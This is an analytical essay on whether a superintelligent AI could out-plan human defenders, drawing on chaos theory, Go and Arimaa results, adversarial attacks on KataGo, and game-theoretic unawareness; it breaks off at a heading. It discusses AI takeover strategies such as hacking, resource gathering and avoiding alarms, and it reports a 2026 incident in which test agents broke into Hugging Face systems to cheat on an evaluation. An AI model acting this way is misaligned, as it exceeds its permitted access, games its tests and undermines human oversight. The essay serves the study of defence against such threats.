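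AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, accepts part of the argument. A longer horizon reduces the benefit of each further increase in intelligence, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the skill needed to perform as well as possible, because finding the best rules of thumb for an unpredictable system and learning when to apply them can be very hard. Heninger and Johnson also doubt that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligent AI, because humans are bad at many things that are perfectly predictable. They think the argument shows that the AI's lead may be smaller than people expect, but not that it is close to zero.

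Barak and Edelman separately discuss how an AI would learn to plan so far ahead. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives a reward when it succeeds. If the reward comes only at the end and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, the system gets through 100 steps about 0.6% of the time, so it has few successes to learn from. Chess avoids much of this difficulty because the rules allow few moves and a program can return to an earlier position and try something else. A large, open-ended action space can therefore hinder the more skilled side too. But the essay dates from 2022, before reinforcement learning became a major part of training language models. A system may also learn about long-term effects by reading about them.

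A reader on the forum LessWrong raised a more basic difficulty for Barak and Edelman. An AI with no advantage in plans that take years will choose short ones where it has an advantage, such as breaking into computer networks and spreading copies of itself. A large action space gives the AI that choice, so defenders would be safe only if every short plan failed.

### Chaos as a limit on prediction

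Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) gives a physical reason why no intelligence could make some predictions. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties about its state grow exponentially with time. The standard example is the weather. Beyond about ten days, forecasts from large simulations are worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. Forecasts have improved at a steady rate, and Heninger and Johnson guess that this took exponentially more computing power because each extra day is exponentially harder to predict.

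For example, suppose that an object's distance from its planned course doubles every hour, and that an observer can measure its position to within 1 centimetre. The observer can predict the position to within a metre for six to seven hours. An instrument a thousand times as precise extends the forecast by only ten hours, and one a million times as precise extends it by twenty. Better measurement and more computing power help, but each extra hour requires twice the precision. At very small scales, quantum uncertainty ultimately limits how precise a measurement can be.

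AI Impacts uses three games to explain what this means for skill. Tic-tac-toe is so easy that humans already play it perfectly, while chess is hard enough that a player could be much better than any human. In pinball, nobody can plan the next shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns, because each bounce magnifies the uncertainty. The table of winning options shows the same pattern, since skill matters most between the easy case and the hopeless one. The number of possible actions doesn't indicate where a contest falls on this scale, as pinball is hard to plan even though players do little except press two buttons.

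The human brain may be partly chaotic too. Heninger and Johnson report that where chaos occurs in neurons, uncertainty typically grows by a large factor in less than a second. Where behaviour depends on this chaos, even a perfect copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original, so an AI could not plan a conversation by rehearsing it many times on a simulated listener and choosing the words that worked. They conclude that people may be harder to manipulate than some writers assume. They don't claim to have settled how much of human behaviour is chaotic, and much of it is plainly predictable.

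One reader answered that manipulation doesn't require this kind of prediction, since human manipulators often succeed without it. A manipulator also may not need to know in advance who will be persuaded, if the message reaches enough people. If a message has a 1% chance of persuading any given person, independently of the others, sending it to 500 people has a 99.3% chance of persuading at least one.

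### Correcting course

Another of Heninger and Johnson's readers objected that intelligent beings forecast the weather but also build roofs and carry coats, which work in many kinds of weather. An expert pinball player can't predict a long series of bounces, but he can keep the ball in parts of the table where his next shot is fairly easy to control. On this account, intelligence consists largely of steering events towards a goal.

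In the example of the drifting object, an agent that sets the course once and never checks it again could be 168 kilometres off after a day, since 1 centimetre doubled 24 times is nearly 17 million centimetres. An agent that measures the position every hour and corrects the error it sees is never more than 2 centimetres off, even after a year. The second agent has no better instruments and can't forecast any further ahead, but it makes thousands of short predictions instead of a single long one, which would be impossible.

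This kind of control works only while the agent can see what is happening and act on it. If the agent loses contact for ten hours, the object can drift about 10 metres off course. The correction needed is then about 500 times as large, and may be more than the agent can manage. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the weather, which people can partly control by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust what they do each day. A reader suggested that if an AI had to keep correcting a person's behaviour in this way, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to end its control.

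The two arguments about unpredictability therefore rule out some kinds of plan and leave others almost untouched.

| Kind of plan | Does unpredictability prevent it? | What the plan needs |
|---|---|---|
| A long chain of events set off by one action | Yes, if the chain passes through a chaotic system | Impossibly precise knowledge of the starting state |
| A strategy over years that shows no measurable progress until the end | Largely, according to Barak and Edelman | Accurate long-range judgement, and people willing to trust it |
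| A long plan that the agent corrects as it goes | No | Continued observation and the power to intervene |
| A short plan, such as breaking into a network | Usually not | Technical skill and speed |
| Gathering money, computing power or allies for later use | Usually not | Time, and no effective resistance |

AI Impacts gives an extreme example in which an AI confined to a computer says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, and the consequences lead step by step to factories that build deadly machines. Chaos makes such a plan absurd, but Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that few people's worries about AI depend on one. They add that chaos is hard to prove in systems with many variables, and that engineers can sometimes remove it or make it irrelevant, for example by running a train on rails.

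Plans to gather resources are harder to dismiss. A reader argued to Barak and Edelman that wealth and technology can keep growing for long periods, whereas the weather always returns to its usual range. Barak replied that a simple rule can usually capture such a trend, and that anything a more complex analysis adds will mostly be noise in the long run. That may limit the AI's advantage in forecasting, but an AI that can't foresee what it will need in ten years still has good reason to collect money and computing power, because they are useful in many futures.

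Defenders can correct course too, and one of Heninger and Johnson's readers thought that this could make up for being considerably less intelligent than the opponent. People who observe a system closely and respond quickly can undo a distant opponent's interference before it grows, unless the opponent can disable them first. They can also make some decisions using random numbers that the opponent can't predict or influence, as the guard does when he chooses a door at random. The opponent then has to keep intervening to have much effect, which gives the defenders more chances to notice the interference.

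## What games of different sizes show about skill

People play Go on boards of three sizes under the same rules, so it is a natural test of whether a larger action space widens gaps in skill. Two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The full board has 361 intersections (19×19), and the smaller ones have 169 (13×13) and 81 (9×9). The weaker player can start with extra stones, and the number needed to make the game even is a measure of the gap in skill.

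### One extra stone on three boards

On the full board, one extra stone offsets a gap of about one amateur rank, because players set the ranks that way. On smaller boards it offsets more. In *Handicap & Komi for 9×9 and 13×13 Boards*, Bonobo collected two handicap tables from a German forum, and other players replied with their clubs' tables. In these tables, a stone is worth 2.2 to 4 ranks on 13×13 and 5 to 7 on 9×9. The figures based on the most games are 2.2 and 6, which the organiser of a Dutch children's club settled on over seven years and many thousands of games.

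A handicap stone is worth about as many points on a small board as on a large one. In the forum thread *Handicap Games*, a player used KataGo, a very strong open-source Go engine, to estimate the value of each extra stone, and got roughly 15 points on 9×9, 11 on 13×13 and 13 on 19×19. Another user warned that KataGo had never trained with handicaps on the smallest board, so the 9×9 figure is partly guesswork. Dividing these estimates by the Dutch club's figures gives the value of one rank in points.

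| Board | Moves in a typical game | Ranks offset by one stone | Points per stone | Points per rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 40–50 | 6 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 13×13 | 95–120 | 2.2 | 11 | 5 |
| 19×19 | 250–300 | 1 | 13 | 13 |

A player one rank stronger therefore gains about five times as many points on the full board as on the smallest. But the game also lasts about six times as long, so the gain is roughly five points per hundred moves on every board. A commenter in *Site suggestion*, a thread about unfair handicaps on small boards, used the same idea of a constant gain per move to justify valuing a stone at 2 ranks on 13×13 and 4 on 9×9.

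A longer game also makes the stronger player more likely to win, even if each move offers no more choice. The player's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of moves, while the standard deviation due to luck grows only with the square root of that number. As an invented example, suppose the stronger player gains an average of 0.05 points per move, with independent random swings that have a standard deviation of 1 point. After 45 moves, the expected lead is 2.25 points and the standard deviation is 6.7, so the stronger player is ahead about 63% of the time. After 275 moves, the expected lead is 13.75 points and the standard deviation is 16.6, so the stronger player is ahead about 80% of the time.

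Skill gaps matter more on larger Go boards, but most of the effect could come from the number of decisions rather than the number of options at each one. Go results can't be used to separate the two, because a board with more intersections also takes more moves to fill. If the number of decisions is what matters, a conflict decided by one or two choices would be like a game on the small board, even if each choice had a million options. The figures are also rough. Ranks come from the full board, strength on one board doesn't perfectly predict strength on another, and one Dutch club has used 7.5 ranks per handicap stone on 9×9 for decades.

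### Choosing how complicated the game becomes

The players also influence how complicated a game gets on a board of any size. KataGo learned this from an unusual kind of practice, as its main developer, David Wu (lightvector), explains in *KataGo new run*. In a small share of its self-play training games, one side searches up to eight times as many possible continuations per move as the other but starts at a disadvantage in stones or points. The same neural network plays both sides, and an extra input indicates which side it is playing.

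The network first learns that the side with more search wins more often than the position alone would suggest, and then that this difference is larger in complicated positions than in simple ones. So it learns to play aggressively when it has more search and solidly when it has less, even giving up small amounts of territory to avoid a sharp fight. Neither side ever plays badly on purpose. A trick that works too well for the stronger side soon stops working, because the same network also learns to avoid it as the weaker side. This leaves general ways of using or resisting an advantage in search.

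In handicap games, earlier versions of the network began by invading all four corners at once. The new network stopped doing this, perhaps because those invasions settle the corners too quickly and make the game easy for the weaker player. titotal used the same principle when he swapped pieces against Stockfish, but here a program discovered it from both sides without studying human games.

In chess, stronger players tend to sustain more complicated positions. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (Cerioli, Lee and Servedio, 2025) compared 1,200 games between grandmasters with 1,200 between top engines. It represented each position as a network of which pieces attack, protect or control what, and computed a number (the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix) that rises as the pieces become more entangled. Grandmasters reached the highest peaks, mostly in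 openings they had memorised, but they simplified soon after they had to rely on their own calculations. The engines kept positions complicated for much longer. Among humans, the sum of this number over a game rose roughly in line with Elo rating, and it was highest in slow games, where players had more time to think.

In Go, the relation with skill is reversed. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used a similar measure in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* and found that entanglement falls from novices to masters, because beginners start local fights they can't finish. Random moves produced more entanglement than almost any real player's moves. An entangled position is therefore not a sign of skill in itself, and strong players stand out by being able to handle it. Professionals have played more entangled games since AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program, beat the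 champion Lee Sedol in 2016, although the rise began around 2008. In balanced positions, their error rate still climbs steadily through the late middle game, while the engines' error rate stays low.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, tested how far a human can use this knowledge. He played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, and announced beforehand that he would avoid fighting and protect his lead. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that the plan failed in the first game at KataGo's second move, an approach to a corner from an unusual distance. Shin thought the move was a mistake that lost about one point, but it made a month of preparation useless, and he lost the game.

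The second game began with an intricate corner sequence. Shin followed it for more than fifty moves without an error, and by the end a quarter of the board was settled, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. That report says KataGo started the sequence, but the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), says Shin chose it to shrink the open part of the board. Either way, KataGo had less room to catch up, and Shin won by 4.5 points. His decisive move, however, cut a large white group in two and started the kind of fight he had promised to avoid. He said he would not have risked it if he had been short of time. He won the third game by 11.5 points.

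*Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that before the match, many experts said one win would be a success, and some analysts suggested that as many as six stones might be necessary. People overestimated the engine here, although they had underestimated it in odds chess. Wu had earlier put the gap to the best professionals at about two stones under tournament time limits. The match conditions also helped Shin, who had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not think during his turns. Shin wasn't confident that he could beat it consistently at two stones.

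He also remarked that KataGo is "too perfect" and takes no desperate risks when it is behind. Wu similarly thinks strong human players are better than KataGo at giving very large handicaps, because its training taught it little about what weaker humans find hard. He thinks anyone building a serious handicap engine should start by modelling human play. In this match, KataGo was therefore more like Stockfish playing without its queen than like the versions of Leela trained for odds. The commentator Park Jung-sang thought that humans would have struggled even with three stones if they had not trained with AI for ten years, which is relevant to defenders in general.

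### A game designed to be too large for computers

The board game Arimaa was an attempt to make play hard for computers by giving players many possible actions. Omar Syed, a computer engineer, invented it with his son Aamir after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Two people can play it with an ordinary chess set. Each starts by arranging their pieces in any of about 65 million ways. Because a turn can combine up to four steps, players have an average of about 17,281 possible turns to choose from, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, compared with roughly 35 in chess.

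Early chess programs examined nearly every continuation to a certain depth. This is impractical in Arimaa, where looking one turn ahead for each side means about 300 million possibilities, compared with about 1,200 in chess. Syed (2015) recalls offering $10,000 for a program that could defeat the top human player before 2020. The program had to run on ordinary hardware and beat each of three strong players in a short series. Humans won convincingly every year for more than a decade.

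In 2015 a program called SHARP beat the three defenders seven games to two. Its author, David Wu, later built KataGo. Wu (2015) credits several innovations that made the search more selective and major improvements in how the program judged positions. According to Harvard SEAS's *alumni profile david wu ab 11*, SHARP concentrated on the moves most likely to succeed, as human players do, and paid little attention to the rest. Wu had first entered the challenge in 2008, and he says one lucky experiment in the final year brought a huge improvement.

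If a program could reliably narrow 17,281 turns to the best 100 (an invented figure), looking one turn ahead for each side would mean checking 10,000 possibilities instead of 300 million. The search model in the last section assumed that each side examines options at random, and SHARP shows how much the model's conclusions depend on that assumption. The large action space had favoured humans only because they were better at ignoring bad moves. That advantage disappeared once a program learned to ignore them too, even though the game was as large as before.

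Go followed the same course on a larger scale. Early in this century, professionals could still beat the best programs after giving them a handicap of ten or more stones, because Go has too many possible moves for exhaustive search. Then programs learned which moves were worth searching, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one without a handicap. Size hurts whichever side relies on a search method that doesn't scale, and the history of both games shows that which side this is can change suddenly. A claim that the real world is too large for AI therefore needs evidence from current systems.

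### Unfamiliar games

The games so far have fixed rules, and programs could practise them millions of times. An open-ended contest might put an AI in situations it has never practised, which humans are supposed to handle well. The ARC Prize Foundation built a test of this, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), using small interactive environments that are like simple video games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning.

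Humans can solve every one of these environments. When the test was released in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50%, which looked like strong evidence that unfamiliarity severely handicaps AI. In July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, and on September 3 the foundation reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These three results are comparable because they all come from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working context.

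Much of the gap that remained in September was therefore due to the supporting software rather than to unfamiliarity itself. The environments are small and contain no opponent trying to make the player fail, so the scores can't show how an AI would cope with people who keep inventing new obstacles. But they are strong evidence against any defence that relies on AI learning unfamiliar rules slowly, because most of that weakness disappeared within six months.

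Older results on language models need similar care. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1 against programs that play perfectly or nearly so. It drew 70% of its games of tic-tac-toe but none at Connect Four or chess. The larger action space may not be the cause, because the games also differ in how easily they can be drawn. The first player can force a win at Connect Four, so a draw there requires a mistake by one side, and almost nobody draws with Stockfish at chess.

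Measured against chance, however, o1's individual moves were arguably better in chess, the larger game, than in Connect Four. o1 chose one of the solver's top three moves 46% of the time in chess and 83% of the time in Connect Four. A player choosing at random would do so less than 10% of the time in a typical chess position, but at least 43% of the time in Connect Four, because it has only seven columns.

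### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

The best evidence that a large action space can help the weaker side also comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program only to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of their games at settings where KataGo is far stronger than any human. Yet human amateurs could beat the program easily, because it had learned to lead KataGo into one kind of position that KataGo misjudges rather than to play Go well.

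In its main attack, the program sets up a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a large ring, and then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo rates the ring as safe until the ring can no longer be saved, although a competent human can usually see the danger. The attack still won most games even when KataGo searched ten million positions a move. Positions like these rarely arise when KataGo plays against itself, so its training gave it little practice in judging them.

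A human can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the attacking program's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot with no computer help during play. He had no handicap, unlike Shin, who needed two extra stones and outstanding play to win. The same method worked against other superhuman Go programs.

Finding the trick was much harder than using it. The researchers had grey-box access, meaning they couldn't change KataGo's network or see inside it, but could get its response to any position at any time. KataGo also stayed frozen while the attacking program trained against it in as many games as needed, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. An AI in a real conflict would be unlikely to give its opponents such practice. Defenders who had built the AI might still have a copy to practise on, which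 would be an unusually valuable part of their home advantage.

Wu added examples of the ring positions to KataGo's training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none reliably stopped newly trained attacking programs. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring, so training against known examples had evidently not taught the programs to handle the ring in general.

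Weaknesses are hard to repair for both sides. A large action space contains many situations that neither side has practised, so a very strong player can have a serious weakness without knowing it, and so can human institutions. A more capable AI would be better at searching for weaknesses in those institutions, and it could study human behaviour in public records at leisure. The Go attacks show that a side that is weaker overall can win by searching for its opponent's weaknesses, but they don't show which side would find a decisive one first.

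### When variety of style stops mattering

The attacking program beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacking program. As in rock-paper-scissors, no single ranking by strength can describe these results. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) represents a game's strategies as a shape. Strategies higher up generally beat those lower down, and the width at each height shows how many strategies of about the same strength beat one another in cycles. The paper proposes that for most games people enjoy, the shape is narrow at the bottom, very wide in the middle and narrow again at the top, like a spinning top.

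"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that a game can have a large number of strategies at middling skill levels that beat one another in a circle. Suppose each player can make enough free choices to send the other n bits before either a win or a loss becomes impossible. Then about 2^n strategies can each be given a number. Each strategy encodes its number in its early moves and decodes the opponent's number from theirs. Both then play towards the result that a prearranged table lists for that pair. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a circle through all the listed strategies, in which each beats the next and the last beats the first.

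Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for any pattern of wins and losses among 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Rock-paper-scissors allows none, because the first action decides the result. The number of ways for one strategy to beat another therefore grows enormously with the size and length of a game. But the strategies in this proof lose on purpose whenever the pattern requires it, so nobody would seriously play them. The proof also gives only a lower bound on how wide the middle can be.

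The narrow top is a hypothesis, which Czarnecki and colleagues tested on samples of strategies from nine games. One reason to expect it is that a style of play can lose to a counter-style only if it has a weakness, and stronger players have fewer weaknesses. At the tip, a player who follows a best mixed strategy gets at least the value of the game against every style, so a counter-style gains nothing. A surprising opening may win many games among club players, but it should win very few among players close to perfection.

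However, a program can be far better than humans and still be well below the tip. KataGo is much stronger than any amateur, but the ring attack shows that it is still at a level of skill where the right counter-strategy wins almost every game. Czarnecki and colleagues mention similar cases in video games, where human players found ways to exploit OpenAI Five, a program that played the team game Dota 2 at a very high level. In an open-ended contest nobody knows how high the tip is, and an AI far more skilled than its opponents could also be well below it. The defenders might then have a winning counter-strategy without ever discovering it, as human Go players did until a program trained against KataGo found the ring attack.

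## Options the defender has not thought of

Before a program found the ring attack, Go players had no opinion about how likely it was to work, because it had never occurred to them. Game theorists call not knowing that an option exists "unawareness", and distinguish it from being unsure whether anyone will use the option. A guard who is unsure which of two storerooms a thief will choose can hedge by dividing his nights between them, but he can't hedge against a theft from a cellar he has never heard of.

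### How unawareness differs from uncertainty

Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, adds unawareness to an older distinction between risk and ambiguity. Under risk, people know all the relevant possibilities and can give each one a probability. Under ambiguity, they know the possibilities but struggle to assign probabilities. Under unawareness, they have never thought of some of the possibilities. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2007), in *Unawareness, Beliefs and Games*, give each person a vocabulary for describing the world. A person's probability for an event outside this vocabulary is undefined rather than zero.

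Whether people have ruled out an event or never conceived of it affects how they respond to warnings. *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2012) gives an example in which a decision maker must choose between two policies on an expert's advice. One policy is right in normal conditions and the other in an emergency. The expert knows which conditions hold, wants the same outcome as the decision maker, and would face a heavy penalty for lying. The expert then recommends the emergency policy. A decision maker who had given the emergency a probability of zero can work out that the expert would recommend this only in an emergency, and follows the advice. One who has never conceived of the emergency decides that the expert is behaving irrationally and ignores the advice. A surprised decision maker may also invent a wrong explanation, such as that the expert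 is working against him.

Being unaware of an option also differs from not having it. In another of their examples, two people want to go to a concert together. She prefers Bach and he prefers Stravinsky, but he would most like a Mozart concert in another town, which he can reach only if she lends him her car. If she keeps the car, he can infer that she expects to enjoy herself more than she would at the Mozart concert. She would enjoy only Bach that much, so he goes to Bach too. But if he has never heard of the Mozart concert, he can't infer anything from her failure to mention it. Defenders who know about an attack can likewise learn something when the opponent doesn't use it.

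Schipper gives a short proof that standard models of knowledge leave no room for unawareness. Such a model lists every possible state of the world, and people know whatever is true in all of them. Suppose a guard is unaware of a cellar. He can't know that he is unaware of it, because he would then have the cellar in mind. He lacks this knowledge in every state on the list, so according to the model he must know that he lacks it. But a person who is unaware of something is also unaware of being unaware of it, so the guard can't know that he lacks this knowledge. Because of this contradiction, nobody in such a model can be unaware of anything. Newer models avoid the problem by giving each person a separate and possibly shorter list of states.

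### A small game solved twice

In a new version of the storeroom game, invented for illustration, the owner can keep his gold at home under guard or send it to a bank overnight, which costs 0.8 of a bar. He replaces any stolen gold in the morning. If the thief can only enter one of the two rooms, the guard's best mix holds the average loss to 0.75 of a bar, so the owner keeps the gold at home. But the thief has a third option, which is to tunnel into the north room and take all three bars there, wherever the guard stands.

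| What the owner knows about (invented example) | His best choice | Loss he expects | Loss he suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two rooms | Keep the gold at home | 0.75 | 3 |
| The two rooms and the tunnel | Use the bank | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The owner reasons correctly in both cases, and the thief has the same three attacks. Unawareness loses the owner 2.2 bars because it leads him to turn down a defence he already has.

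Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, represent such a situation with several descriptions of the same game. One describes the game as it really is, and the others describe it as a player believes it to be, or as somebody thinks a player believes it to be. Here the thief's description includes both the tunnel and the fact that the owner's description lacks it, so the thief can predict that the gold will be at home. In equilibrium, each player makes the best reply within the game they think they are playing. Halpern and Rêgo prove that every game of this kind has at least one such equilibrium.

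Unawareness can also make a side miss an opportunity. In Halpern and Rêgo's example, player A can stop, which gives both players a payoff of 1, or pass the turn to player B. A knows of only one reply by B, which would leave A with nothing, so A stops. But B has another reply, and A would have passed if A had known that B would use it. Halpern and Rêgo also mention dishonest companies that rely on customers not knowing they can complain. Defenders may also have options they don't know about, and an opponent has no reason to point them out.

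An option can harm the side that wrongly believes it is secret. In a game from *Games with Unawareness* (Feinberg, 2021), Alice has a third action that she thinks Bob has never considered. If she were right, Bob would expect an outcome worth 3 to each of them, and she could get 4 by using the secret action. But Bob knows about the action, and knows that Alice doesn't realise this. He chooses his best reply to it, which leaves Alice with 0 and himself with 1. Bob would do better to tell Alice that he knows, because she would then abandon her plan and they would get 2 each.

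### Preparing for an unknown attack

People can suspect that they have overlooked something without knowing what it is. Schipper (2022), in *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness*, extends the formal models to include this suspicion. Halpern and Rêgo model it by adding a "virtual" move to a player's description of the game. The player doesn't know what the move is and can only estimate how good or bad the result might be. They compare this to a chess program, which looks ahead to a certain point and then estimates how good the position is.

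An owner who has never thought of a tunnel might still assign a probability q to the thief having some way of taking all three bars. His average loss at home would then be 0.75 × (1 - q) + 3 × q, which is more than the bank's charge of 0.8 if q is above about 2.2%. A slight suspicion therefore justifies using the bank, because the bank protects the gold against every way into the building. It doesn't help the guard decide where to stand.

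A defender can't design a countermeasure to an attack they haven't thought of, but they can choose defences that work against many attacks or limit the losses from any attack. Halpern and Rêgo give the example of a country that makes peace overtures because it suspects its enemy has some unknown technology. A player might also delay a decision, hoping to learn about more moves.

The probability of an unknown attack is hard to estimate. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, argue that people can have inductive grounds for thinking that they are overlooking something, even though the standard logic of belief does not allow that belief. If unknown methods had surprised the owner on 3 of the last 100 nights, he might set q at 3% and use the bank. But he has dealt only with ordinary thieves, so he may not be able to infer much about a far cleverer one. Defenders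 facing an AI more capable than any before it would have the same difficulty.

### How a surprise loses its force

The owner discovers the tunnel after the first theft and uses the bank from then on. The surprise adds 2.2 bars to his losses only once, so over 100 nights it raises his average nightly loss from 0.8 of a bar to 0.822.

Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, distinguishes discovery, which adds possibilities a person hadn't conceived of, from learning, which rules possibilities out. In his first example, a manager can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent, who has a third action that she is unaware of. She delegates, and the agent uses the third action, which gives him a payoff of 10 and her nothing. Next time she does the job herself. Schipper argues that the first outcome should not count as an equilibrium, because playing the game changes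 how the manager sees it, so the outcome can't last. He also proves that in any finite game, a series of discoveries made through rational play can reach a point where further play reveals nothing new.

Some options may remain hidden even then. In Schipper's second example, the manager has an action that the agent doesn't know about, and the agent would discover it only by making a move that looks worse to him than another. He never makes that move, so he never learns that it would have led to the best result for both of them. Schipper thinks such lasting differences in awareness are probably typical of real life. Defenders who never test a system because it has never caused trouble may likewise stay unaware of its weaknesses.

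Schipper assumes that players care only about their payoff in the current game, which rules out a patient opponent. Suppose the north room usually holds three bars but holds 300 on one night of the year. A thief who doesn't expect anyone to find the tunnel should save it for that night. Until then the owner's losses look normal, and afterwards he may have no gold left to protect. Surprise therefore matters most when the first use of an option is decisive, because the defenders have no chance to use what they learn from it.

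A surprise also becomes less effective only if the defenders can work out what happened. An owner who finds the shelves empty knows something went wrong, but not whether to fill in a tunnel or dismiss a dishonest guard. Other owners learn from his experience only if they hear about it. Halpern and Rêgo point out that when investors use an unfamiliar strategy in a financial market, others may become aware of it. Attacks on private computer systems are less visible, so other possible victims depend on someone reporting the attacks.

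### Plans that defenders would not recognise

Defenders have a harder time if they couldn't have thought of the plan at all. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as it did by making those moves. A weaker player therefore can't predict all of a stronger player's moves. Even an AI that is less capable than humans overall may be unpredictable if it searches among options that humans handle badly.

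Arbital calls an AI strongly uncontainable if it knows facts that humans don't and can use them in plans that humans wouldn't recognise as successful. People in the 11th century would have understood a plan to cool a house with water from a nearby river, but a sketch of an air conditioner wouldn't have shown them why it should work, because they didn't know the facts it relies on. Having people inspect such an AI's plans in advance offers little protection, even if the AI hides nothing.

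On this view, defenders who have blocked every plan they can imagine have proved little about their safety, especially if the AI thinks of different plans. Suppose there are a million possible plans, one in 200 would succeed, and the AI can examine 1,000 chosen at random. It has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that would succeed. If the defenders block 1,000 plans, also chosen at random, the chance is still 99.3%, because the two lists hardly overlap. If the defenders think like the AI and block 90% of the successful plans it would find, the chance falls to 39%. They would have to block 99% to reduce it to 5%.

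Blocking known plans is therefore worthwhile when the opponent is likely to think of the same ones, and AI tools that search in a similar way to the opponent could increase the overlap. But the defenders can't measure the overlap by looking at their own list. Some people who worry about containment would assume at least a one-in-three chance that it is impossible for any superintelligence whose options go beyond checking mathematical proofs. This is a cautious rule, and no data support the figure.

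### What an unknown plan would still need

Defenders may be able to stop a plan they have not foreseen if they know of, and control, something that every plan needs. The rogue AI titotal describes depended on humans for electricity and servers, whatever its plan was. Any plan might also need computer chips, or people to do physical work.

Suppose the storerooms are on an island with one bridge, and a guard on the bridge catches nine thieves out of ten. Even with the tunnel, the average loss falls from 3 bars a night to 0.3, and the guard doesn't need to know about the tunnel. But he can't stop a thief who has a boat or already lives on the island.

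Arbital's air conditioner example shows how this argument can fail. An 11th-century ruler who wanted to stop people from cooling their houses might have put guards along the river, since every method he knew of needed cool water. An air conditioner needs electricity instead, which he would not have thought to control. Defenders can be unaware of inputs as well as plans, and they may believe that an input is essential only because every plan they know of uses it.

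Electricity and chips are a stronger case today because an AI that runs on computers needs working hardware and power whatever it plans to do. But it may not need a particular data centre, or enough power for anyone to notice. Defenders must also be able to tell which machines it is using, unless they are prepared to cut off everyone, and they must act before it has its own supply.

Human labour is harder to control because so many people can provide it, often without knowing what it is for. In an Arbital example, a tic-tac-toe program reaches the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its human opponent. Almost any bystander would do, and they wouldn't have to know that a program was paying. Defenders are in a better position when a plan needs the consent of one particular person who has reason to be suspicious.

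### The July attack on Hugging Face

A July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, tested some of these ideas. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, AI agents gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and moved through a number of its internal systems over a weekend. The company didn't yet know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that the agents were its own. It had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, and the agents had looked for the test's solutions on Hugging Face's servers.

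Hugging Face noticed the attack through a monitoring system that uses language models to pick out real threats from security alerts. Its staff then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The staff closed the weaknesses that had let the attackers in, revoked the credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. OpenAI says its security team also discovered the unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already stopped it on its own systems when the two teams made contact.

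This gives some support to the argument from known inputs. Hugging Face didn't have to predict the agents' next action, because anything they did there required access to its machines, which it could revoke. Control of its own hardware was part of its home advantage. The agents' need for electricity and chips was less useful to Hugging Face. OpenAI was running the models and could have switched them off at any time, but Hugging Face didn't know whom to call. OpenAI deactivated the research model after the incident.

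The response came too late to stop the agents from reaching their goal. By OpenAI's account, they found a way to get information that would let them cheat on the test. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets it hosts. But if they had done something irreversible that weekend, catching them a few days later might not have helped. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

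When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had not anticipated this, and switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. It now advises other organisations to have such a model ready before an attack. A defence that seems available may fail when the defenders first try to use it, and discovering this in a rehearsal does less harm than discovering it during an attack.

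This episode is a poor model of a takeover attempt. OpenAI had deliberately made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had left off safeguards that it uses in its public products. OpenAI claims in its later technical report that those safeguards would have recognised the activity as unsafe. It also says all the evidence suggests that the agents were fixated on solving the test. An AI trying to take power would have more reason to wait and to avoid anything that might set off an alarm.

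### Warnings that people missed

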